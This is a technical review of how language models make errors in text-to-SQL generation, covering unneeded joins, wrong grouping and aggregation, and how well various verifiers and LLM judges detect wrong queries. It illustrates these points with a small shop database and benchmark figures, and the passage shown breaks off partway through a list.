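The best automatic measure comes from SQLens, a system by Gong and colleagues that looks for signs of error in a query. One of these signs is what they call a suboptimal join tree. SQLens lists the tables whose columns the query uses outside its join conditions, finds the smallest set of joined tables that connects them, and flags the query if it uses more. The faulty revenue query uses only orders.total outside its join condition, so it needs one table, but it uses two and gets flagged.

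Gong and colleagues applied this to three systems that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Their paper gives the number of wrong queries caught and the precision, from which the other figures follow:

| System | Flagged queries | Share of 1,534 (%) | Wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 176 | 11.5 | 130 | 46 |
| MAC-SQL | 98 | 6.4 | 61 | 37 |
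| CHESS | 78 | 5.1 | 43 | 35 |

These systems over-joined in roughly 5% to 12% of their queries, and between a quarter and nearly half of those still returned the right result. Queries flagged for over-joining were wrong more often than the rest. For MAC-SQL, 62% of flagged queries failed, compared with about 39% of all its queries.

An extra table isn't necessarily the cause of a wrong query, since hard questions may lead to both extra tables and other mistakes. When the researchers had the model rewrite MAC-SQL's flagged queries with only the essential tables, 16 wrong queries became right and 7 right ones became wrong. Most of the 61 wrong queries had another fault as well, or the model failed to remove the table properly.

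The rule can also flag necessary joins and miss unnecessary ones. "Which customers have placed an order?" needs a join to orders, but a correct query may use no column from orders outside the join condition, so the rule would flag it. The rule would probably miss the unneeded table in the Spider cars query, because the query takes the model name from that table.

Still, the automatic rule flags between 9% and 16% of each system's wrong queries, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' hand labels. Those labels imply that about 12% of wrong BIRD queries include an unneeded table.

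Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) used a cruder rule in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, flagging any query with more joins than the gold query. They tested five Anthropic and OpenAI models on an expanded set of BIRD questions. Redundant joins were less common than either references that conflict with the schema or clauses that the gold query lacks. But if the gold query uses a subquery and the model gets the same rows with a join, this rule counts the join as redundant. Moore and colleagues didn't check the labels against human judgement.

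### Why models over-join

The only explanation with direct experimental support is that some models join tables because they appear in the prompt. In the EvoSchema experiments, small fine-tuned models did this but GPT-4 was barely affected, so the explanation fits small fine-tuned models best. It also suggests that schema linkers may cause extra joins when they keep every table they are unsure about, though the experiments on linkers didn't count extra joins.

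A second explanation is that models repeat joins that are common in their training data. Designers usually normalise relational databases, storing each fact once and splitting the data into many tables linked by keys. A name then typically sits in a lookup table, and a query has to join that table to get it. A model trained on thousands of these queries may add the lookup table even where the name is already available without it. The cars query and the detour from client to district through the accounts both fit this explanation, but each is a single case and neither rules out another cause, so it remains a conjecture.

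Matching column names may also mislead models. Both order_lines and payments have an order_id column, so joining them directly looks natural, but doing so produces the six-row table above. The evidence here, such as the effect of the CHESS bug that hid foreign keys, concerns wrong keys more than extra tables. Dave and colleagues report in their survey that models often invent joins, or leave out necessary ones, when the prompt doesn't state how the tables relate. Neither the bug nor the survey isolates the effect of similar names.

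Over-joining may also persist because benchmarks that compare only query results don't penalise an extra table that leaves the result unchanged. Training with the same kind of reward doesn't penalise it either.

Developers evidently see unnecessary joins often enough to write rules against them. *APEX-SQL* prompts the model to check whether a single table holds everything needed to answer the question before considering a join, and to prefer the simplest solution.

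### Does a longer join path make a question harder?

Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026) found in *SQLMorph* that accuracy on BIRD questions falls steadily as the number of joins grows. Richardson, also using BIRD questions, found it almost flat.

SQLMorph starts from an existing question and its gold query. A program picks an unused table that the schema connects to the query and inserts it with a valid join condition. GPT-4o then rewrites the question to match the new query. Malekpour and colleagues used this method to generate 6,873 new questions from BIRD's 1,534, each with a query that returns at least one row.

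Malekpour and colleagues drew 480 queries, 120 each with one, two, three and four joins. They balanced the databases and kept the numbers of filter conditions and output columns the same in every group. They then ran DIN-SQL, MAC-SQL and CHESS, all on GPT-4o. Accuracy fell with every added join and reached 15% or less at the higher counts. After reading the failures, they attributed most of them to the changed joins and a smaller share to other errors, such as a missing DISTINCT.

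A longer question also brings a longer prompt, with more tables and notes. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the questions DIN-SQL got wrong and put the original, shorter version of each into the prompt built for the longer one.

| Joins in the longer question | DIN-SQL got it wrong | Shorter version then right | Shorter version also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| 2 | 65 | 27 | 38 |
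| 3 | 75 | 26 | 49 |
| 4 | 79 | 19 | 60 |

Malekpour and colleagues conclude that the extra join is itself a cause of failure, since the shorter version recovers some answers in every group. That is fair, but the number recovered hardly changes from one join to three and then falls, while the number of questions that DIN-SQL fails in both versions grows. SQLMorph generally adds one table at a time, so the original behind a four-join question usually needed three joins already. The steady decline may therefore reflect harder originals or more cluttered prompts as much as the added join, and this control can't separate these causes.

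The size of the drop is uncertain too. If the control used all 120 questions in each group, 79 failures at four joins would mean 34% accuracy for DIN-SQL, well above the 15% reported for the higher join counts. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the questions are also doubtful. The researchers checked 58 by hand, chosen because their join patterns don't occur in BIRD. Seven had lost the original intent and eight more didn't make the added join clear, so about a quarter were unfair to any system. On these 58, CHESS and DIN-SQL did worse than on the original questions, but MAC-SQL went from wrong to right on ten and from right to wrong on only five.

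Inserting joins mechanically can also introduce a fan-out into the gold query. If the program added order_lines to the shop's revenue query, the gold answer would become 380, and a model that correctly answered 180 would be marked wrong. Malekpour and colleagues discard joins that already follow from others, and they check that results aren't empty, but neither step would catch this error.

Richardson's design has the opposite strengths. People wrote the questions, so each join is there because the answer requires it. But the questions in each group also differ in other ways, and a question with a long join path may need only a simple calculation. Richardson partly controlled for this with a statistical model that included all the features, and in that model having a join was associated with slightly fewer errors. The groups are fairly small, though, with only 164 questions that had no join,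 so the margin of error is about eight points either way, which could hide a modest decline.

Both results can hold if the difficulty of a join depends on how clearly the question and schema indicate it. An annotator who needs four tables usually mentions the things those tables hold, and BIRD's schemas mostly declare their keys. A join added by a program may have no such cue. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, Richardson's figures are the better guide to ordinary questions on small, well-documented databases, while SQLMorph's show how systems perform when the join path is hard to infer. Both studies used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so the newest models may perform differently.

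## Why do models group and aggregate when they should not?

A query can read the right columns from the right tables and still aggregate them at the wrong level. An unnecessary join can cause this by repeating rows, as when joining order_lines raised the shop's calculated revenue from 180 to 380. GROUP BY and aggregate functions can cause the same error without a join.

### Grain

The grain of a table or result is what one row stands for. In the orders table, one row is one order. Suppose the shop's owner asks who has spent the most, and how much:

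```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY spent DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The join produces three rows, one per order. GROUP BY collapses them into one row per customer, SUM adds up each customer's totals, and the query returns Ana with 150. If the model adds o.order_id to the GROUP BY line, each order becomes its own group, so SUM has only one number to add and the query returns Ana with 100. The name is still right, so the owner may not notice. If Cy's only order had been for 120, the faulty query would have named Cy.

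Averages depend on grain too. The average order value is 180 divided by 3, or 60. A query that first averages the orders for each day gets 75 for 3 March and 30 for 4 March. Averaging those gives 52.5, because the single order on the 4th counts as much as the two on the 3rd together.

WHERE filters rows before they are grouped, while HAVING removes whole groups afterwards, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. A condition on a customer's total therefore belongs in HAVING. In WHERE, the same threshold would be compared with each order separately.

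The table gives a shop example of each common fault. All the faulty queries run without an error.

| Fault | Question | Correct answer | What the faulty query does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded GROUP BY | What is the shop's revenue? | 180 | sums the totals by date | 150 and 30 |
| Extra grouping column | Who spent the most, and how much? | Ana, 150 | groups by customer and order | Ana, 100 |
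| Aggregate of an aggregate | What is the average order value? | 60 | averages the daily averages | 52.5 |
| MAX in place of COUNT | How many orders has Cy placed? | 1 | takes Cy's highest order number | 3 |
| Filter before grouping | Who has spent more than 120 in all? | Ana | keeps only orders above 120 | nobody |
| Missing DISTINCT | How many customers have ordered? | 2 | counts the customer numbers in orders | 3 |

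The last answer is especially plausible, because the shop does have three customers.

### When "average" is already a column

The word "average" in a question can refer to a calculation or to a stored figure. *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD's school database, a question about the charter number of the school whose average writing score is 499. The column AvgScrWrite already holds each school's average, so the gold query keeps the rows where it equals 499. The model's query instead grouped the schools by charter number, averaged AvgScrWrite within each group, and used HAVING to keep the groups where the result was 499.

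If each charter number belongs to one school, the two methods agree, because the average of one score is that score. If two schools share a number and scored 498 and 500, the model's query would return them even though neither scored 499. The model's query also leaves out schools with no charter number, which the gold query keeps, so the results could differ for that reason alone.

In the stadium question from Pourreza and Rafiei, the model made the opposite mistake and returned a stored column called "average" instead of doing a calculation. They classed this as a schema-linking error, so a count of aggregation errors can miss cases like it.

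A model can also skip an aggregation that the question needs. Gong and colleagues describe a BIRD question that asks for the ten players taller than 180 with the highest average heading accuracy. The database has several records per player, but the model's query sorted the individual records without averaging them, so one player with several high ratings could take several of the ten places.

In all three cases the model had to know what one row represented. Schemas list columns and keys but seldom specify this, and a column name such as AvgScrWrite doesn't show whether the average covers a school's pupils or a larger group.

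### Extra columns bring extra groups

If a query outputs an aggregate next to an ordinary column, standard SQL normally requires that column to appear in GROUP BY. A model that adds an extra column to the output of such a query therefore has to group by it too, which makes spurious grouping easy to produce.

Adding a column to GROUP BY is harmless when the column has only one value per group, as a customer's name does, but it splits the group when the column varies within it, as order_id does. In one example from Gong and colleagues, the gold query finds the five cities with the lowest total school enrolment. The model's query also outputs the enrolment figure and groups by both city and enrolment. Each group then contains only schools in the same city with exactly the same enrolment, so the query mostly ranks individual schools, and a city can appear more than once.

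The same rule complicates any automatic count of needless grouping. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes an evaluator that accepts a GROUP BY, even when the user never mentioned groups, if three conditions hold:

- the query outputs at least one aggregate;
- it outputs at least one ordinary column;
- GROUP BY includes all of those ordinary columns.

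Without this exemption, the evaluator would mark a lot of valid SQL as wrong. But the query that returned 100 for Ana also meets all three conditions, so another check has to catch it.

Human annotators also make the opposite error of grouping by too few columns. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* (2026) describes corrections to faulty gold queries, one of which grouped films by title alone and so merged films that share a title. The corrected query groups by both the film's identifier and its title.

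DISTINCT can fail for a similar reason, since it compares whole output rows. Chen and colleagues found a Spider question that asks for the names and ranks of the three youngest winners across all matches. The gold query sorts the matches by the winner's age and takes the first three distinct pairs of name and rank. A young player who won matches at different ranks is counted more than once, and on Spider's data all three rows are the same person.

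### How common these faults are

The best recent figures come from *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), which tested four models on questions about published statistics. A dimension here is a category, such as region or year, that breaks a figure down. The table shows the percentage of each model's queries for the English questions that had each fault.

| Fault | GPT 6 | Claude 5 | Qwen 3.8 | Llama 4 |
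|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aggregation | 4.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 19.9 |
| Extra dimensions | 14.2 | 20.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Missing dimensions | 17.7 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 22.8 |

The models received the correct tables, so these errors don't come from failing to find them. Llama 4 added dimensions much more often than it left them out, while GPT 6 did the reverse. An extra dimension isn't always an extra grouping column, because a query can also use a dimension as a filter. Still, over-grouping may be mainly a problem in weaker models, with stronger ones making mistakes in both directions.

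In the hand count by Liu and colleagues, however, older models left out a needed GROUP BY, ORDER BY or HAVING clause about two and a half times as often as they added an unneeded one.

Gong and colleagues' SQLens system checks for one narrow kind of spurious grouping, a GROUP BY with no aggregate function. Such a clause usually just removes duplicates, which the question may not call for. On BIRD's 1,534 development questions, the check flagged 64 queries from DIN-SQL, 27 from MAC-SQL and 2 from CHESS, far fewer than the system's check for unneeded tables flagged. About two-thirds of the flagged queries from DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL returned the wrong result. The grouping check does not apply to a query that outputs a sum, so it would miss the query that gave Ana 100.

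Aggregation errors make up a larger share of failures on business questions than in most earlier counts, though they are still not the main problem. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to use long company documents, attributes 10.0% of failures to wrong aggregation, including the wrong grouping level, function or denominator, and 54.6% to wrong filters. Each failure has only one label, so a query with both a bad filter and a bad grouping is probably counted only under the fault the annotator thought primary.

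### MAX, COUNT and one misleading hint

Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, examined confusion between aggregate functions. They gave 10 BIRD questions to each of 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, 50 times per question. Of the 5,500 resulting queries, 930 did not return the expected result. The researchers reviewed these by hand and recorded 1,730 errors, using Shen and colleagues' categories.

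One category covers a wrong aggregation structure. Its errors divide as follows:

| Error in the aggregation structure | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| MAX and COUNT confused | 44.16 |
| Needless MAX | 15.80 |
| Needless COUNT | 5.41 |
| Other | about 35 |

One of the ten questions weakens Eizaguirre and colleagues' conclusion that models have trouble telling MAX from COUNT. The question is "Which year has the most number of races?", and BIRD's note on it reads that the most number of races "refers to max(round)". The gold query contradicts the note by counting the rounds in each year. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the note and took the highest round number in each year.

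If a season's races are numbered from 1 without gaps, the highest round number equals the number of races, and both queries find the same year. Likewise, the shop's highest order number is 3, the number of orders, until somebody deletes one. Eizaguirre and colleagues say the answers to this question failed mainly because they included the maximum as an extra column. The researchers left the question out of their main results because most models scored so low on it.

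This one question probably accounts for a large part of the 930 wrong queries. Five of the models had between 50 and 57 wrong queries each, and both Claude Opus models had exactly 50, as one would expect if a model failed the same question in all 50 runs and answered nearly everything else correctly. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how often models confuse the two functions in general. The test had only ten questions, and repeating each one 550 times doesn't make the sample more varied. The researchers also warn against treating the results as absolute.

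In 627 cases, the result contained the expected data plus columns nobody had asked for, and about three-quarters of those results had just one extra column. These columns mostly did no harm beyond causing the query to fail the test, but in a query with a GROUP BY, an extra column can split the groups.

### Building a query up step by step

A model might group wrongly because it misunderstood the data from the start, or it might add the faulty clause only when it writes the full query. In an experiment that bears on this, Moore and colleagues used a program to cut each of 500 BIRD gold queries into simpler queries that still ran, giving 1,384 in total. GPT-4o mini wrote a question to match each one, and five models answered the questions from the simplest version to the full one. The researchers then used rules to compare every answer with the gold query and the schema, and to label the errors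 in six categories.

The researchers calculated two probabilities for each error category. Recurrence is the chance that an error appears in the final query if it appeared in an earlier step, and emergence is the chance that it appears there if it did not. For most categories, recurrence was clearly higher. For example, a model that named a nonexistent column in a simple version of the query was relatively likely to make the same kind of mistake in the full one. "Clause abuse" was the exception, with comparatively high emergence.

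Most final errors can be new even when the recurrence rate is much higher than the emergence rate. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have an error in an early step, and 6 of those have it again at the end. If 9 of the other 90 develop the error only at the end, recurrence is 60% and emergence is 10%, but 9 of the 15 final errors are new.

Clause abuse is also much broader than spurious grouping. The rule flags a query that contains any of the following when the gold query doesn't:

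- a GROUP BY, HAVING, ORDER BY, LIMIT or OFFSET clause;
- an additional AND or OR;
- another type of join, a set operation, a named subquery, or syntax specific to one database system.

Many correct queries break this rule. To find the shop's largest order, the gold query might use a subquery with MAX, while the model sorts the orders by total and takes the first. Both return order 1, but only the model's query contains an ORDER BY and a LIMIT. Moore and colleagues did not report GROUP BY separately.

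One explanation, offered as speculation, is that a full query has more places for an extra clause. Longer gold queries also leave more room for harmless differences in style, which would produce the same pattern. When the prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers, recurrence generally rose and emergence generally fell. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3% without the history and 37.6% with it.

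The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, released between 2023 and 2025. The best answered 42.8% of the full questions correctly, so the results may be of little use in judging the models of late 2026.

### What SQLite lets through

The standard versions of Spider and BIRD run on SQLite, a small database system that is unusually permissive about grouping. Suppose a model tries to list each customer's spending with an order number:

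```sql
SELECT c.name, o.order_id, SUM(o.total)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id;
```

Ana has one row in the result but two order numbers, so the query has no single correct value for order_id. SQLite runs it anyway and returns one of the two. A reply in the forum thread *Can this simple query be optimized?* quotes SQLite's documentation, which calls a column like order_id "bare" because it is neither grouped nor inside an aggregate function. If the query's only aggregate is a single MAX or MIN, SQLite takes bare column values from a row that holds that maximum or minimum. Otherwise the choice of row is arbitrary.

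Stricter systems reject the query. According to the MySQL manual, the 1992 SQL standard banned all such columns, but later versions let a system accept a column if the grouping columns determine its value. The customer's name is allowed under the later rule because customer_id is the primary key of customers, so each ID has only one name, but the order number is not. MySQL has enforced this check by default since 2015, and PostgreSQL has a similar rule.

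A model working with a strict database therefore at least gets an error message. But PostgreSQL's message gives two possible fixes, which are to add the column to the GROUP BY clause or to use it in an aggregate function. If the model adds it to GROUP BY, the query runs but lists Ana twice, with 100 and 50. A strict database also doesn't catch a needless GROUP BY whose columns are all properly grouped, or a MAX that should be a COUNT.

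Some gold queries rely on SQLite allowing a query to output a column that it neither groups by nor aggregates. One from BIRD's trading-card database, reproduced by Gong and colleagues, outputs a card's name and artist but groups only by artist. An artist can have many cards, so SQLite takes the name from one of them. A model can identify the right artist and still fail because its query returned a different card's name. In a Spider example from Chen and colleagues, the question is which make has more than one team, and the gold query outputs the make but groups by team.

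### When the question leaves the grain open

Some questions have no single correct grain. If the owner asks "What do customers spend on average?", at least three answers are defensible:

- 60 per order;
- 90 per customer who has ordered (150 for Ana and 30 for Cy);
- 60 per customer on the books, counting Ben as zero.

The second and third differ only in how the query treats Ben. A left join keeps him with a NULL total, but AVG skips NULLs, so the result is still 90 unless the query converts his total to zero.

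A benchmark accepts only one of these readings. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives an example in which the word "district" led the model to keep only the rows marked as districts. The gold query took the highest value in the whole table, regardless of row type. The model's reading seems at least as natural, but it counts as an error. Anyone who labels such failures by comparison with the gold query will record a grouping or filtering mistake when the real problem is an ambiguous question.

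In ordinary use there is no gold query to check against, and the owner can't tell from the number 90 alone which customers it covers. If the answer were "90 per customer who has placed an order", she could see that it leaves Ben out.

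## Can a verifier tell a wrong query from a right one?

A verifier uses the question, the schema, the SQL and sometimes the data to judge whether a query answers the question. It has no gold query to compare with. Verifiers range from a check that the query runs to systems that make several model calls and take over 90 seconds per question.

Researchers often compare verifiers by AUROC, the probability that a verifier scores a random correct query above a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a verifier gives three correct queries scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.3. The correct query scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong query, so the AUROC is 0.67.

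Richardson made the widest comparison, measuring how well each signal below separated GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones on 800 BIRD questions (eight queries per question, 45.1% accuracy).

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Its tables and columns are close in meaning to the question | 0.553 |
| Agreement among the eight samples on the result | 0.613 |
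| Agreement on the query's structure | 0.619 |
| The probability the model gave to its own query | 0.669 |
| Agreement on the query's exact text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Because many of BIRD's gold queries are faulty, even a perfect verifier would score below 1.0 here. The signals' ranking is more trustworthy than their exact scores.

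### Running the query, and asking again

Checking that a query runs takes almost no effort, but it did not help Richardson tell wrong queries from right ones, because wrong queries run and return rows about as often as right ones.

Asking the model the same question several times takes more compute, but the size of the largest group of matching queries can then serve as a confidence score. The idea is that a model will repeat itself when it can answer correctly. This works best when the model is unsure and its queries vary. On questions that needed a nested subquery, agreement on the text reached 0.804 because the samples differed so much when the model was wrong.

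Agreement between queries works worst as a check when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the shop's owner asked about orders and all eight queries add up payments.amount, they agree but are all wrong. Easy questions produce more of these unanimous mistakes, and agreement scored 0.638 on the 575 simpler questions, compared with 0.690 on the 225 that needed more computation.

### Rules that check the query against the database

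A program can also look for specific signs of error. SQLens, a system by Gong and colleagues, checks for 14. One is an "empty predicate", a condition that matches no rows. Another is an "incorrect join predicate", which matches columns that the database doesn't treat as joinable. Nine of the signs come from the database, its query plans and general rules of thumb, and the other five come from a single call to a language model.

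The table shows BIRD results for three systems, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first number in each cell is precision, the percentage of flagged queries that were wrong. The second is coverage, the percentage of all the system's wrong queries that the signal flagged.

| Signal | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL | CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From the database* | | | |
| Abnormal result | 100 / 37 | 100 / 7 | 98 / 13 |
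| Empty predicate | 96 / 47 | 76 / 8 | 81 / 11 |
| Incorrect filter in subquery | none flagged | 76 / 3 | none flagged |
| Incorrect GROUP BY | 69 / 5 | 67 / 3 | 50 / <1 |
| Incorrect join predicate | 100 / <1 | 93 / 2 | 100 / <1 |
| Suboptimal join tree | 74 / 16 | 62 / 10 | 55 / 9 |
| Table similarity | 73 / 5 | 67 / 6 | 63 / 6 |
| Unnecessary subquery | 92 / 1 | 63 / 10 | 100 / <1 |
| Value ambiguity | 66 / 6 | 58 / 5 | 39 / 6 |
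| *From a language model* | | | |
| Column ambiguity | 89 / 18 | 75 / 3 | 50 / 5 |
| Evidence violation | 91 / 15 | 87 / 4 | 43 / 1 |
| Insufficient evidence | 82 / 12 | 62 / 3 | 41 / 3 |
| Model's self-check | 87 / 43 | 65 / 8 | 50 / 16 |
| Question–clause linking | 87 / 12 | 61 / 6 | 53 / 5 |

About 61% of DIN-SQL's queries were wrong, 40% of MAC-SQL's and 32% of CHESS's, so flagging queries at random would give those precisions. The value-ambiguity signal's 39% precision on CHESS is barely better than the 32% from guessing. The most reliable signals detect blatant failures, which the better systems seldom produce. No signal caught more than 16% of CHESS's errors. Queries flagged for wrong join keys are nearly always wrong, but that signal found only 1, 13 and 2 wrong queries in the three systems, respectively.

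None of the 14 tests specifically for fan-out. Suppose the owner asks for the shop's revenue and the number of order lines. A query that joins orders to order_lines on the right key uses only the tables it needs, but returns an inflated revenue of 380 along with the count of 5. Snowflake's rule would catch this error because it allows a sum only on columns from the most detailed table in a join.

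SQLens combines the signals by treating each as an unreliable vote. It estimates each signal's reliability from how often the signals agree, without seeing any correct answers, and trains a classifier on the result. The classifier found 45% of MAC-SQL's wrong queries at 63% precision. Claude, asked only whether each query was correct, found 8% at 66% precision.

Much of SQLens's apparent advantage comes from where each method sets its threshold for flagging a query as wrong. When Claude gave a confidence score instead of a yes or no, its AUROC was 0.646 on MAC-SQL's queries, against 0.643 for SQLens. Claude was also slightly ahead on queries from CHESS and from a plain prompt. SQLens ranked queries clearly better only for DIN-SQL (0.815 against 0.730), whose errors were the easiest to spot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many of its own queries, and a lower threshold for flagging them would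 have caught many of the errors it missed.

### Another model as the judge

Richardson gave each judge the schema, the question, BIRD's note of outside knowledge and the query, and told it to act as a strict SQL reviewer. The OpenAI models had to answer YES or NO, and Richardson used the probability they gave to YES as the score. Claude gave a number from 0 to 100.

Both strong judges beat the best agreement score by about 0.1, more than chance would explain. Adding the agreement score to GPT-4o's verdict didn't help (0.754 against 0.770 for GPT-4o alone). Combining GPT-4o with Claude, a judge from another company, in a simple statistical model raised the result to 0.822. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so they often failed on different queries.

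The judge needs to be strong relative to the model that wrote the query. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.724 when judging its own queries but 0.677 when judging those of the better GPT-4.1-mini, whose mistakes are subtler. On 490 Spider questions, GPT-4o scored 0.712, compared with 0.618 for agreement. Judges from late 2026 would probably do better, though the models they judge have improved too.

In one of Richardson's tests, the judge scored 0.692 when given only the question and the SQL. Adding the schema barely changed the score (0.688), and adding BIRD's notes raised it to 0.724. The judge apparently compares the wording of the question with the computation in the query and makes little use of the table definitions. That could work on any database, but it won't catch a query that uses a plausible column containing the wrong data. The notes could reveal that error, but a company's own database rarely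 comes with any.

A judge can also reject correct queries. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, checked a GPT-4o-mini judge already in use on a telecom company's customer data. They labelled 234 queries by hand, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had rejected 148 (77%) of the 192 correct queries. That rate applies to a sample chosen to contain disputed cases. The judge's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.04 on that sample and 0.42 on 200 random queries.

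About two-thirds of the false alarms had the same cause. One column holds a grade of A, B, C, D, E or z, all valid codes. The judge also received the first ten rows of each result, and when an E or a z appeared there, it rejected the query for including invalid grades, though the question hadn't asked to exclude any. Removing the result rows from the prompt cut false alarms from 77% to 7%, but the judge then missed 60% of the wrong queries, up from 14%.

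Newer judges largely solved the problem on that database:

| Judge | Kappa, disputed sample | Kappa, random sample | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (self-hosted) | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The data is a single table of 43 columns, so these figures don't cover errors in choosing between tables. On a BIRD bank database with cryptic column names, the false-alarm rate rose for all three newer judges, from 4.7% to 17.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 3.7% to 7.5% for Qwen, and from 1.6% to 7.5% for Opus. With 106 questions, 7.5% is only eight cases, but all three rates moved in the same direction.

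### Joins and GROUP BY

Richardson also calculated the AUROC separately for questions whose gold query contained a given feature.

| Gold query contains | Questions | Agreement | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 137 | 0.716 | 0.813 |
| A nested subquery | 50 | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| CASE | 63 | 0.666 | 0.728 |
| GROUP BY | 69 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| DISTINCT | 123 | 0.584 | 0.639 |
| ORDER BY | 163 | 0.645 | 0.678 |
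| At least one join | 636 | 0.674 | 0.779 |
| An aggregate function | 350 | 0.735 | 0.773 |

The judge scored highest on nested subqueries and arithmetic, though simple agreement did almost as well on subqueries. Its score on joins is close to its average for the whole set because 636 of the 800 questions involve a join. That score doesn't show whether the judge can spot a wrong or unneeded join, which would have to be tested on queries whose join errors a person had labelled.

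GROUP BY is the only feature on which the judge did worse than simple agreement. The gap of 0.042 could easily be chance, because the model got only about 20 of the 69 questions right, which puts the margin of error on the judge's 0.609 at about 0.15 either way. Still, the judge's score on grouping was the lowest in its column, perhaps because schemas seldom specify a table's grain.

### Translating the query back, and testing it on invented data

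Alrashed and colleagues at Google built two verifiers that do more than ask a model for an opinion.

Their round-trip critique has one model translate the SQL back into a question without seeing the original question. A second call rates how well the two questions match from 1 to 5, and the verifier rejects anything below 4. For the query that sums payments.amount when the owner asked for the total value of each customer's orders, a faithful translation would be "How much has each customer paid?", which is easy to distinguish from the owner's question.

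Fan-out is a harder case. A query that joins orders to order_lines and sums orders.total is clearly meant to calculate revenue, and a model could well translate it as "What is the total value of all orders?"

Synthetic execution works like a unit test. A model generates a small database that fits the schema and computes the right answer to the question on it. The verifier then runs the query on that database and rejects it if the result differs. Suppose the database has one order for 100 with two lines. The right revenue is 100, but a query that counts the order total once per line returns 200, so the verifier rejects it. If the order has only one line, both figures are 100 and the error passes. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee coverage of such cases.

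They tested both on queries that a strong Google system had written for Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, and on the benchmarks' gold queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the verifying. For the baseline, they asked it directly whether a query was correct.

| Verifier | Wrong queries flagged (%) | Correct queries flagged (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2 | 15.8 | 41 |
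| Synthetic execution | 40.5 | 16.9 | 51 |
| Flagged by round trip or synthetic execution | 59.8 | 30.5 | over 90 |
| Flagged by any of the three | 63.6 | 32.6 | – |

The paper's headline figure, in the bottom row, is 64% of errors flagged, but almost a third of correct queries were flagged too. Combining the checks helps because they often miss different errors. If round-trip critique and synthetic execution missed errors independently, both would miss 39% of them, close to the 40% that both missed.

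Some of the gold queries counted as false alarms were in fact wrong. From their hand check of 90 rejected gold queries, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution flags about 4% of correct queries (99% interval 2% to 9%) and 59% of wrong ones. They made no such estimate for the combined checks. If the adjustment is about right, testing a query on invented data works much better than it appears to in the table, and its main drawback is the 51 seconds it takes.

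The researchers also read 40 verdicts from the combination of round trip and synthetic execution. The wrong queries it accepted mostly left out output columns or had filters that were too loose, such as an OR in place of an AND. The errors it caught included missing sums and groupings and data from the wrong table. Ten cases of each kind are too few to estimate rates.

### Verifiers trained on some databases and used on others

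A large model is a slow and expensive judge, so researchers have tried to train small ones. They usually have a model write many queries, then run the queries, label each by whether its result matches the gold result, and train a verifier to predict the label.

Richardson did this with 6,400 labelled queries from the eight BIRD databases. The "familiar" column below gives each verifier's AUROC on databases it had trained on. The "unseen" column gives its average AUROC over eight runs, each of which trained on seven databases and tested on the one left out.

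| Verifier | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on simple features, including agreement | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text-classification model | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o without training | – | 0.710 |

On familiar databases, the small verifiers matched GPT-4o's overall score of 0.770. On unseen databases, they did no better than checking whether the samples agree, and on each of the eight databases GPT-4o beat the two trained verifiers that Richardson compared it with.

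Part of the drop may come from how the scores are averaged. GPT-4o scores 0.770 when all the questions are pooled but 0.710 when the same questions are scored separately for each database. Pooling gives a verifier credit for recognising that one database is harder than another, even if it can't tell right from wrong queries within either. If the familiar-database scores are pooled, as seems likely, the loss on an unseen database is nearer 0.05 to 0.08 than the 0.11 to 0.14 in the table. A loss of that size would still remove much of what training adds.

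Richardson tried several ways to close the gap, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.659:

- Adding 20 Spider databases to the training data gave 0.682.
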